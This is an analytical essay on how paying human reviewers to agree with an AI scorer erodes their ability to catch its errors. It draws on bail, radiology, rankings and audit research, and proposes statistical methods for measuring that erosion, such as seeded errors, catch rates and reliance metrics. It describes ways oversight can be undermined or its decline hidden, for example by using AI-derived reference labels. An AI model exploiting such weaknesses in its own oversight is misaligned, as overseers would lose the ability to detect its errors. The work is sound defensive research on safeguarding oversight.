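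An algorithm can change the penalty for a decision even when no employer has set a target. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the public may blame the judge. If an official tool recommended the release, some of the blame goes to the tool.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated this effect from that of the information an algorithm provides. Judges in Kentucky already had access to a score for each defendant's risk of being rearrested or failing to appear in court. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In June 2011 the state kept the same scoring but added a recommendation that judges not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

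Albright compared how bail changed for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with how it changed for high-risk defendants, who did not get the recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% in the first two groups. The recommendation added no new information about the defendant, so it should have changed nothing if judges cared only about risk.

Some of that increase may have come from the scores, because the new policy also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, even though any judge could see that they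 were low-risk.

A simplified version of Albright's model shows how blame could produce this result. Let p be the chance that a released defendant commits an offence or fails to appear, M the cost to the judge if that happens, and D the cost that the judge attaches to keeping someone in jail. The judge is lenient when pM is less than D, or when p is below D/M. If the recommendation takes on a share s of the blame, the limit rises to

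D / [(1 − s)M]

If M is five times D, the judge is lenient up to a 20% risk. If the recommendation reduces the judge's blame by a quarter, that limit rises to about 27%, even though the judge's view of the defendant hasn't changed.

The change in decisions is well documented, but the motive is inferred. Judges could also see from the recommendation what the state wanted, and some may have complied for that reason or because the suggested decision was easiest. The 2025 paper describes the results as consistent with "reducing their liability". In the abstract that the Minneapolis Fed now publishes, Albright refers more broadly to "changing the cost of certain decisions", which allows for these other explanations. Whether the rise in lenient bail was an improvement depends on how many of the people released went on to miss court or commit crimes, and on how many would otherwise have waited in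 jail for no good reason.

Elections provide another test because they make the consequences of a visible mistake worse for the judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have brought little benefit to justify the harm to the people jailed. This is the clearest sign in any of these settings that conformity made outcomes worse. But judges who simply became harsher before an election would also follow more recommendations to detain, even if they weren't using the algorithm as cover.

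More overrides would not necessarily improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. A penalty on overrides might well have improved those judges' average decision. It would also have deterred the other 10%, whose overrides were at least as good as the algorithm's recommendations. A court that could tell the two groups apart would do better to penalise bad overrides than all overrides.

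### What a radiologist risks by disagreeing

Doctors face a more serious version of this problem because patients can sue them. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to hold the radiologist liable for the same mistake if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. The jurors gave individual opinions about a written scenario, so the experiment doesn't show how a real jury would decide after hearing evidence and deliberating. It also didn't measure what radiologists do in response.

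A radiologist who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to defer to the AI, but mainly when it flags something. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad for her as a false alarm, she should order further tests whenever she thinks the chance of cancer is above 1/21, or about 5%. If overruling the AI makes a miss twice as bad for her, the threshold falls to 1/41, or about 2.4%. She would catch a few more cancers and send many more healthy patients for further tests. When the AI flags nothing, she risks little by ordering tests, and the AI's result gives her some protection if she doesn't.

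Experiments on AI-assisted reading usually leave out the threat of penalties. The British mammogram readers dismissed many of the software's false marks, but they were reading a test set, so no patient could sue them. In a clinic that keeps every dismissed mark on file, the same readers might dismiss fewer.

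## Foreseeing how people adapt to permanent scoring

Most experiments on AI advice and AI grading last an hour or two, but a company that installs an AI scorer may keep it running for years. In that time overseers learn how it scores, some leave, and managers start basing decisions on the scores. Historians and sociologists have studied what long exposure to measurement did to schools, universities and workplaces, mostly through interviews and documents. These sources seldom show how large an effect was or what would have happened without the measure, so the research is most useful as a source of predictions that a company could check.

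### Foucault on people who may be watched

The best-known account is in *Discipline & Punish* (1995 edition), a history of the prison by the French philosopher Michel Foucault, first published in 1975. In the chapter *The means of correct training* (1977), he argues that armies, schools and hospitals learned to control large numbers of people with three simple techniques.

Hierarchical observation means arranging a place so that supervisors can easily see the people below them while someone above can see the supervisors. In some French parish schools, the teacher appointed pupils as "observers" to record who was talking or had left the bench, and as "intendants" to watch over the other pupil officers. An overseer scored by an AI is in much the same position as those observers.

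Normalizing judgment means comparing people with a standard and with each other, then rewarding or punishing them for the difference. Falling short counts as an offence even if the person has broken no rule. The École Militaire in Paris sorted its pupils into classes with different epaulettes, and for a time put the worst in a "shameful" class that wore sackcloth. In church schools that ran a points system, a pupil could use a ten-point privilege to cancel a six-point penance and get four points back. Foucault argues that constant ranking pushes people to become alike. Chinese judges who must justify any departure from earlier rulings face a similar pressure. An annotator with unusual labels would face it too, whether the labels were careless or perceptive.

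The examination combines observation with judgment and leaves a written record, which turns each person into a "case" that officials can compare with others. The church schools wanted to examine their pupils every day. An AI scorer goes further by making every annotation part of the examination.

In the next chapter, *Panopticism* (1977), Foucault turns to the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. A ring of backlit cells surrounds a tower, and blinds hide the inspector inside. Bentham wanted the inspector's power to be "visible and unverifiable", so that a prisoner could always see the tower but never know whether anyone was looking. Foucault claims that these prisoners enforce the rules on themselves, so the inspector hardly needs to watch.

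Self-policing can be useful, and hidden gold questions rely on it. A reviewer who imagines an expert checking each answer will read carefully. But if she imagines an AI checking whether each answer matches its own, the same habit will lead her to repeat the AI's mistakes.

AI scoring differs from Bentham's design in two ways. Bentham relied on people not knowing when they were being watched, because one inspector couldn't watch everybody, whereas Scale AI's Archie checks every annotation. Bentham also intended the public to be able to enter the tower and check the inspector's work, but annotators can rarely inspect the system that scores them or find out how often it is wrong.

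### What rankings did to law schools

The most detailed study of long-term measurement is *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007), which examines how American law schools reacted to the rankings that *U.S. News & World Report* has published every year since 1990. It draws on more than a hundred interviews with administrators, professors and staff, and explains the schools' reactions by two mechanisms.

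One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a belief produces the behaviour that makes it true. At the time of the study, surveys of each school's reputation made up 40% of its ranking. Respondents who knew little about a distant school could rely on its previous rank, which then helped determine its next one. Strong applicants also preferred higher-ranked schools, and their test scores raised those schools' rankings further.

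The other mechanism is commensuration, or putting different characteristics on a single scale. A school that trains local lawyers and a school that trains legal scholars appear on the same list, where their difference in purpose looks like a difference in quality. Small gaps also start to matter. The same would happen to reviewers with a weekly score. If two reviewers are each right 95% of the time and an organisation scores 100 items from each, their scores will differ by two points or more in over 60% of weeks through luck alone.

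Schools changed their priorities to suit the ranking formula. They moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores, and careers staff spent time tracking down graduates for the employment statistics instead of advising students. Some schools also gamed the numbers by encouraging applications from people with little chance of admission, so that they could reject more applicants, or by putting students with low scores into part-time programmes that the ranking didn't count.

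Interviews can't establish how common each practice was, and law schools faced other pressures in those years. But many of the changes match details of the formula so closely that the ranking must explain a good part of them. For example, schools would otherwise have had no reason to treat part-time students' test scores differently.

A self-fulfilling prophecy could also arise in annotation, if a company trains the next version of its scorer on labels made under the current one. In the earlier example, an AI flags only 40% of rule violations that rely on slang, so a reviewer who wants to match it should never flag them. Suppose that reviewers who ignore the score flag 80% of these violations, and that the next AI flags them as often as the reviewers' labels do:

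| Share of reviewers who predict the AI's verdict | Slang violations the next AI flags |
|---|---|
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 20% |

If fewer than half of the reviewers predict the AI, its successor improves. At 60%, flagging becomes worthwhile again for anyone who is at least 82% sure, so honest labels become more common. If more than half predict the AI, its successor gets worse and reviewers have more reason to pass slang posts. The company would see high agreement in both cases.

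### Audits, indicators and targets

Law schools could see the formula and change what they reported. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, studied a less direct kind of checking in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't watch all of an organisation's work, so they mostly check its systems of control. Organisations respond by producing records that an auditor can verify. Power says this can go wrong through decoupling, where staff produce the records and otherwise carry on as before, or through colonisation, where the audit's values take over the work.

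Suppose a company requires reviewers to justify each rating in writing. Decoupled reviewers would rate as they always had and paste in a stock explanation. Colonised reviewers would start to prefer ratings that are easy to justify, and might mark a response down for a wrong date but not for a cruel tone.

Power's account can explain almost any outcome after the fact, because decoupling and colonisation are opposites. Testing it requires predicting which one will occur. Decoupling should be more likely when a check covers only the paperwork, and colonisation when it covers the judgments themselves. An AI that scores every label leaves overseers little room to keep their real work separate. *The Discipline of Rankings* (Sauder and Espeland, 2009) gives a further reason to expect colonisation. It uses Foucault to argue that law schools couldn't decouple their work from the rankings because staff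 had partly adopted the rankings' standards as their own.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more generally in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a schools project in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on test results taught pupils the answers to questions from the test.

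In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 essay on audits of British universities.

Goodhart's point applies directly to a company that finds, before it scores anyone, that its best annotators also agree most with the AI. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no items. A careful annotator is right on 95% and a careless one on 75%, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. Once the company pays for agreement, a third kind of annotator appears, who skips the reading and guesses the AI's verdict correctly 95% of the time:

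| Annotator | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Catch rate on AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Careless | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Predicts the AI | 95% | 86% | 5% |

Agreement ranks annotators correctly when all of them are either careful or careless. Once the company starts paying for agreement, the person who catches almost none of the AI's errors ranks highest. Agreement still identifies the careless annotator, so Strathern's wording is too strong. Neither Campbell nor Goodhart says how far or how fast a measure will decay, which depends on how easily people can raise their scores without doing the work.

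### Freelancers who couldn't see the criteria

Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied a freelance platform that tried to prevent gaming by hiding its scoring formula. He spent more than three years interviewing people, collecting documents and observing the platform as a registered user.

In *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021), Rahman explains that the old rating system was easy to game and nearly every freelancer had close to five stars, so the ratings did little to help clients choose. The platform replaced them with a score whose workings it kept secret. Some freelancers saw their scores fall after a project where they couldn't detect any problem. One of the most successful compared the new score to a grade based on unknown criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?" Freelancers had no way to appeal.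 Bellesia (2022) notes in *Algorithms and their Affordances* that freelance platforms generally don't reveal exactly how they calculate scores.

Rahman found that freelancers kept adapting anyway, some by experimenting with ways to raise their scores and others by limiting their activity on the platform. Which they did depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had dropped. Freelancers who relied on the platform and whose scores had fallen tried to persuade clients to work with them outside it, at the risk of suspension. Those who relied on it less looked for other sources of work, although no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

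*Invisible cages*, Rahman's 2019 dissertation, calls some of these reactions "superstitious" because workers could never verify what had helped them. Chance alone can sustain such a superstition. Suppose a reviewer who judges 100 items a week, with 95% accuracy on average, has an unlucky week and scores 92. If her accuracy stays the same, her next score has an 87% chance of being higher. If she has started writing longer comments or flagging fewer posts, the change will probably seem to have worked.

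Rahman studied freelancers whose clients judged their work, but did not measure whether that work became better or worse. His study still casts doubt on whether secrecy about how people are scored keeps them honest. So do experiments by Goergen and colleagues, in which applicants adapted to what they guessed an AI assessor would value.

### When the instructions settle the answer

Data workers may have little room for independent judgment even before anyone scores them. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They read 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight clients. *Dispositif* is Foucault's term for a network of ideas, practices and objects through which power operates.

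They found that clients used instructions to impose their own ways of classifying the data. Interfaces and performance metrics reinforced those choices. If a form offers four categories, for instance, a worker can't record that an item belongs in a fifth. Managers and algorithms checked the results, and poverty left workers little choice but to obey without asking questions.

Clients need instructions because labels would be useless for training a model if every annotator used a private definition of "toxic". But checking labels against the instructions can find only departures from them. If a rule is wrong, the scorer will give full marks to a worker who applies it and penalise one who notices the problem and labels differently. Miceli and Posada didn't compare workers who had metrics with similar workers who had none, so they can't say how much the metrics added to the obedience that poverty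 and the instructions already produced.

Workers describe pressure to agree. In 2025 the *Guardian* interviewed people hired through a contractor to rate answers from Google's AI. When two raters disagreed, they were supposed to meet and settle the difference, but one rater said that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into giving way. The record would then show agreement even though neither rater had been persuaded.

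Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019) describes a site in Phoenix where contractors moderated Facebook posts. Auditors checked about 50 or 60 of each moderator's roughly 1,500 weekly decisions, and Facebook staff checked some of the auditors' verdicts. The accuracy target was 95%, and a moderator who rightly removed a post but gave the wrong reason lost credit. Moderators often contested these marks, and one auditor said that some had confronted and threatened him. These moderators plainly hadn't accepted the auditors' standard as their own. However, humans did the checking at this site, and we can't tell from a few interviews how common such conflict is.

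### Whether people really police themselves

Foucault's claim that people who are watched learn to police themselves can be tested by seeing what they do when they know that nobody is checking. If they have absorbed the standard, they should keep following it, but if they were only weighing the risk of being caught, they should stop. The broader claim that measurement changes people is too vague to refute, since more care, less care and protest would all count as changes.

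Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, ran a similar test at a company that raised donations by phone. Callers could earn more by falsely reporting that someone had agreed to give. The researchers varied how many of these false reports the company appeared to catch. A significant share of callers cheated more when it seemed to catch fewer, as people weighing the risk would. Many others didn't react, perhaps because they had absorbed the company's standard or were already honest when they took the job. Whether callers reacted was related to how well they felt the company treated them.

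*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) followed people for longer, using data from badges that recorded whether more than 5,000 staff at 42 hospitals cleaned their hands. Compliance rose sharply when the monitoring began, then slowly declined. When the monitoring stopped, compliance fell below its original level. Baseball umpires' adjustments after a reversal likewise seemed to be gone by their next game. Both cases count against the idea that being watched reliably leaves a lasting habit, although neither is quite like annotation, because washing hands takes little judgment and a reversal is a single event.

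Foucault calls the panopticon a diagram of power in an ideal form, without resistance or friction. Evidence of resistance therefore makes the panopticon a poor forecast of what people will do, though it doesn't refute his description of the mechanism. In 2022 the law schools of Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop giving *U.S. News* their data, and dozens of others followed. The magazine changed its formula and went on ranking them. Yale had been first every year, so it had little to fear from refusing. An annotator who needs next week's tasks is in a much weaker position, and may do what the score rewards while privately thinking the score absurd.

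Measurement can also improve judgment. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) showed that when American weather forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. Forecasters learn the outcome within about a day, and their forecasts don't affect whether it rains. That probably helps them, although the study had no comparison group working without feedback. The AI feedback at ICLR made reviews clearer, and reviewers could ignore it without penalty. An agreement score offers neither an independent outcome nor the freedom to ignore the AI without penalty if it treats the AI's verdict as the truth and pay depends on matching it.

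### Four predictions about scored overseers

When overseers' pay depends on agreeing with an AI and they can see which of their judgments matched, they will agree with it more often over the first months and catch a smaller share of its errors. Their catch rate will fall most for errors that follow a pattern, because people can learn to predict those but not random slips. If the catch rate holds steady or improves as agreement rises, this prediction is wrong, and the overseers are probably learning from the AI.

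People who rely on the work for their income and have recently lost points will adapt most. Those with other options will be more likely to leave, and their disagreements will then drop out of the average. Average agreement could therefore rise even if nobody who stayed had changed, so a company has to follow the same individuals over time to detect adaptation. Rahman's and Miceli and Posada's findings support this prediction only indirectly, and it would be wrong if overseers with other income changed their judgments just as much.

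If the scoring criteria are hidden, reviewers will still adapt, but in different ways. One may write longer comments and another may avoid the harshest rating, each because a better score happened to follow. Reviewers would then disagree more for reasons unrelated to the items they review. If their labels look the same as those of similar unscored reviewers, hiding the criteria has worked better than it did on the platform Rahman studied.

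Most of the conformity will disappear when overseers are sure that nobody is scoring a batch. The call-centre and handwashing studies support this prediction, although Foucault's account implies that the conformity would persist. Labels may still not return to what they were before scoring, because the instructions and form categories will stay the same. A reviewer who has spent a year predicting the AI may also be out of practice at judging for herself.

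## Measuring whether oversight has become worse

If a company scores its reviewers with an AI and they begin to agree with it more often, they may have learned from the AI's better judgments, or they may have stopped contradicting it. The agreement rate can look the same either way. To tell learning from conformity, the company has to find out which of the AI's answers were wrong and count how many of those the reviewers caught.

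### Two groups of reviewers

In an invented example, two groups each review 2,000 items that an AI has labelled as good or bad. The AI is right on 1,800 and wrong on 200. Everyone sees its label before deciding, but only one group is paid for agreeing with it. The last column shows a scored group that reached the same level of agreement only by learning to accept more of the AI's correct labels.

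| | Unscored | Scored | Scored, if they had only learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct AI labels accepted | 1,710 (95%) | 1,746 (97%) | 1,776 (98.7%) |
| AI errors caught | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) | 120 (60%) |
| Agreement with the AI | 89.5% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% |
| Sensitivity | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.47 |
| Threshold | 1.64 | 1.88 | 2.22 |

An ordinary performance report would show the scored group ahead on both agreement and accuracy, even though that group catches 30 fewer of the AI's errors. It also overturns 36 fewer correct labels, so the scoring does net harm if missing an AI error is more than 1.2 times as bad as overturning a correct label.

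Here, sensitivity is how well reviewers tell the AI's errors from its correct labels, and the threshold is how much evidence they need before they override it. The threshold is calculated as −z(share of correct AI labels overturned), which is its distance from the centre of the curve for correct labels. The scored reviewers have a higher threshold and slightly lower sensitivity. If only their threshold had changed, they would still have caught about 51% of the errors. The higher threshold therefore accounts for roughly 9 of the 15 percentage points by which the share of errors they caught fell, and lower sensitivity accounts for the other 6. Changing the rewards might lower the threshold again, but reviewers who have become less able to spot errors may need practice.

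Accuracy is a poor indicator of worsening oversight because reviewers can raise it just by agreeing more often with a good AI. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, showed that even a reviewer who can't tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones becomes more accurate, on average, by agreeing more often, provided the AI is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, such a reviewer who agrees ten percentage points more often becomes eight points more accurate.

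Experiments that report results separately for correct and incorrect advice show the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not make people any better at catching errors. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

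If the labels have only two values, Schoeffer and colleagues' equations allow a company to work out the catch rate from three totals:

catch rate = (1 + accuracy − agreement − AI accuracy) / [2 × (1 − AI accuracy)]

For the scored group, this is (1 + 0.918 − 0.928 − 0.9) / 0.2, or 45%. The calculation magnifies small measurement errors. Here, overstating the reviewers' accuracy by one percentage point would overstate the catch rate by five. The calculation doesn't work with more than two labels, because a reviewer can then replace one wrong label with another.

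### Setting up the comparison

The team should measure each reviewer's baseline catch rate before it switches on the scorer. It should then choose at random which reviewers to score. Randomising reviewers works better than randomising items, because a reviewer who learns to predict the AI on scored items may do the same on unscored ones.

Each reviewer should record a judgment before any AI output appears, and the software should store it unchanged. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) followed this order to avoid anchoring its annotators. The reviewer then sees the AI's label, if the pipeline shows it, and gives a final answer. Comparing the two answers shows whether the reviewer's errors arise before or after she sees the AI's label.

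Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people asked for a first judgment may anchor on it, which could make them catch more errors than they would in normal work. Both groups should therefore follow the same steps. If the normal pipeline doesn't ask for a first judgment, some reviewers in each group should work without one to check whether asking for it changes their behaviour.

A random share of everyone's work, perhaps one batch in ten, should come with no AI advice and no score, and reviewers should know this. If scored reviewers catch as many errors on these batches as unscored reviewers do, they still have the skill and are responding to the incentive. If they catch fewer, they may have formed a habit or lost practice.

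A good AI makes few errors, so the team will usually have to seed the work with items that the AI got wrong. Real errors from earlier work make the best seeds because they look like the ones reviewers will see. *Bias in the Loop* found that people who catch simple errors often miss subtler ones, so the seeds should cover several kinds of error. The team must also keep the seeded AI labels out of the data it delivers.

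To establish the correct label for each item, at least two qualified people should judge it independently, without seeing the AI's or the reviewer's label, and then discuss any disagreement. If they can't agree, the team should report the item separately and not count it as anyone's error. If a calculation or test can settle the answer, the team should use that.

The team should then compare the groups every month, because reviewers need time to learn how the AI behaves. Published research offers little guidance on how long this takes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers had seldom studied how reliance develops over time. Twenty of the experiments tested lay people or crowd workers. If the catch rate falls equally in both groups, the cause is probably something they share, such as harder items or new guidelines.

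### How many AI errors the test needs

Only the items that the AI gets wrong contribute to the catch rate, so a review of thousands of items can still be too small. The number of AI errors needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 60% to 45%, n is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170. A fall to 50% would take about 385 errors per group, and a fall to 55% about 1,530. A small test that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that oversight is as good as before.

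The formula assumes that every error gives independent information. In practice, one reviewer may catch most of the errors she sees and another very few, so ten errors shown to one person tell the company less than ten shown to ten people. To allow for this, multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of AI errors each reviewer sees and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1 and each reviewer sees ten errors, each group needs about 323 errors and 32 reviewers. If each sees 40, it needs about 833 errors and 21 reviewers. Recruiting more reviewers saves a great deal of checking. The company can estimate ρ from the baseline period.

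In the invented example, with 200 errors per group, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would be about 5 to 25 percentage points if the errors were independent. With ten errors per reviewer and ρ = 0.1, the interval would widen to about 2 to 28 points. The fall is probably real in either case, but its size is uncertain.

Seeding errors also saves a lot of work here. If the AI is wrong on 2% of items, experts would have to determine the correct answer for about 8,500 items to find 170 natural errors. They would need to do this only once per item, because both groups can review the same items.

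### Published measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean following an AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both alongside simpler measures, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines RAIR and RSR into a ratio.

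| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first judgment differed from the AI's |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Correct final answers in those cases ÷ all such cases |
| RAIR | Switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right |
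| RSR | Right first judgments kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR) |

RAIR and RSR need a person's first judgment so that they can leave out cases where the AI agrees with it, since those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, using 16 reviews chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. With plain advice, people switched to the AI's correct answer 30% of the time when they had first been wrong (RAIR), and kept their own correct answer 72% of the time when the AI was wrong (RSR), so they mostly stuck with their first answers, right or wrong. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised RAIR to 39%, a barely significant change, and left RSR about the same at 69%.

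Each of these measures can mislead a company that relies on it alone. Raees and Papangelis note that the agreement and switch fractions don't show whether reliance was appropriate. The ratio is 3 both for someone who follows 30% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice and for someone who follows 90% and 30%.

RSR leaves out AI errors that the person's first judgment shares, and this omission matters more for scored overseers. Suppose the unscored reviewers' first judgments were right on 150 of the 200 AI errors, and they kept 120 of those answers. The scored reviewers were first right on only 112 and kept 90. RSR is about 80% in both groups, but if nobody corrected an error after first agreeing with it, the catch rate has fallen from 60% to 45%. The scored reviewers were already anticipating the AI or reading less carefully before they saw its label, so hiding the label would not help. If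 they had first been right on 150 and kept only 90, RSR would have dropped to 60%, and hiding the label might help a good deal.

Schoeffer and colleagues offer a measure, Q, that doesn't need first judgments. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a person places her overrides, given how often she agrees with the AI. For two-value labels, Q equals the catch rate as long as agreement lies between the AI's error rate and its accuracy. Above that range, Q equals the share of her overrides that are right. The scored group agrees with the AI 92.8% of the time, which is above the AI's accuracy of 90%, so its Q is 0.625. This is higher than the unscored group's Q of 0.60, even though the scored group's catch rate is a quarter lower.

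Studies also define over-reliance differently. Some count every final answer that repeats an AI error, while others count only cases where the person's first answer was correct. A company should check which definition a study uses before comparing its own figures with the published ones.

### Using AI to find wrong labels

If a team collects AI errors for seeding by looking for items where the AI disagrees with a stored label, it may include items where the label is wrong and the AI is right. Suppose an AI is right on 98% of items with two possible labels, the stored labels are right on 95%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 68 of every 1,000 items, and the AI will be right on 49 of those. A team that seeded all 68 would mark reviewers down for correct answers on those 49. As the AI improves, wrong labels will account for a larger share of the disagreements.

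*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled. About 11% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images where all 66 of one set of image classifiers disagreed with the original label, 61% were mislabelled. Error rates can be higher in other reference data. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the labels in two datasets that translate English sentences into logic, and correcting them changed estimates of AI performance by up to 23 points.

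AI can help find wrong labels, but many of its flags are mistaken. Guo asked two recent frontier models to check ImageNet labels and counted a label as flagged only if both models rejected it. On randomly chosen images, 32% of the flags were mistaken and the models missed 53% of the wrong labels. On images that classifiers had failed on, where about half the labels were wrong, 14% of the flags were mistaken and the models missed 32% of the wrong labels. In a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, the models flagged only one of about 14 wrong labels that a human annotator found.

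Older models gave mixed results on text. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) found that language models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels in four datasets. Experts who saw neither the original label nor the model's sided with the models in 28% to 62% of these disagreements, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right over two-thirds of the time. The experts checked only the disagreements, so the study did not count errors that the labels and the models shared.

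In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 test questions. They flagged a question if stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject its official answer. Another AI, GPT-5.4, judged that 81% of the 874 flagged questions had a wrong official answer or no single right one. Land and Bikel acknowledge that these judgments aren't independent of the strong models' disagreement with the official answers.

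The method also flagged six questions whose answers experts had validated. On these, weaker models seem to have guessed while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong answer. Human overseers are most valuable for catching errors like these, but the method makes the models' errors look like mistakes in the answer key. Land and Bikel therefore recommend using the flags to choose which answers people review, not to change answers automatically.

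Flags are more trustworthy when they come from a calculation than from a model's judgment. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) checked translations of mathematical statements into a formal language. In one dataset, a numerical test flagged 41 statements that had been labelled correct, and expert review found defects in all of them. In another, 8 of 12 flagged statements were defective.

A team can use any of these methods to decide where its experts look first. The experts also need to check a random sample of items that nothing flagged, or the team will never learn what the AI missed.

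### How the results can mislead

Reviewers may recognise the seeded items and take extra care over them. The team can test for this by comparing the catch rate on seeds with the catch rate on natural AI errors found in a random audit. Seeds also raise the error rate that reviewers see. If an AI is wrong on 2 items in 100, adding 5 seeds more than triples the rate, and reviewers who notice may start to override the AI more often. Using fewer seeds over a longer period reduces this risk.

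Using AI to establish the correct answers can hide a decline in oversight. If the AI scorer supplies the reference answers, it has no errors on record for reviewers to catch. Using a related model is better but still risky. Suppose the related model shares half of the AI's 200 errors in the invented example, and reviewers catch those at the same rate as the rest. A reviewer is then counted as wrong when she catches a shared error and right when she misses it. The unscored group's measured accuracy falls to 90.5% and the scored group's rises to 92.3%, so the scored group's apparent lead grows from 0.3 points to 1.8.

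The team also can't settle the matter by showing once that the AI agrees with people. Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that such a test stops being valid as developers build AI judges into the systems being evaluated, and calls for new human judgments in every evaluation cycle. Even a modest number can help a lot. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested 2,361 social science hypotheses using labels from 18 language models. With 100 human labels alone, they wrongly found an effect about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and AI labels without a statistical correction. Today's models are more accurate, and 100 human labels will often be too few to detect a real effect, but adding AI labels that share the scorer's mistakes won't solve that.

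Some companies check an item only when a reviewer overrides the AI. They can count the correct overrides but not the AI errors that reviewers accepted. In the invented example, 57% of the unscored group's overrides were correct (120 of 210), compared with 62.5% of the scored group's (90 of 144). A manager who saw only the overrides would conclude that the scored reviewers had become better at judging when to override.

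The average catch rate may also change because reviewers leave the scored group. Suppose half of the reviewers catch 75% of AI errors and the other half catch 45%, for an average of 60%. If the better half quit because they find the scoring intolerable, the average drops to 45% although nobody's judgment has changed. If the weaker half leave instead, the average can hold steady while everyone who stays gets worse. The company should therefore report the catch rate for all current work, which shows how well the pipeline is protected, and separately compare each remaining reviewer with her own baseline. It should also compare the baselines of those who left with those who stayed, in both the scored and comparison groups. If the best reviewers are leaving, the company needs to work on keeping them rather than retraining the others to resist the AI.

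## Designing scoring that preserves independent judgment

If scoring has lowered the catch rate, a company can change what its reviewers see, whom they answer to or what they are paid for. Some of these remedies are only proposals. Researchers have tested others, mostly in short experiments with people whose pay didn't depend on matching an AI.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's answer can't anchor a judgment that the reviewer has already recorded. In two experiments published in 2024, Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see an AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. Participants judged simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy more when they saw it before judging than after.

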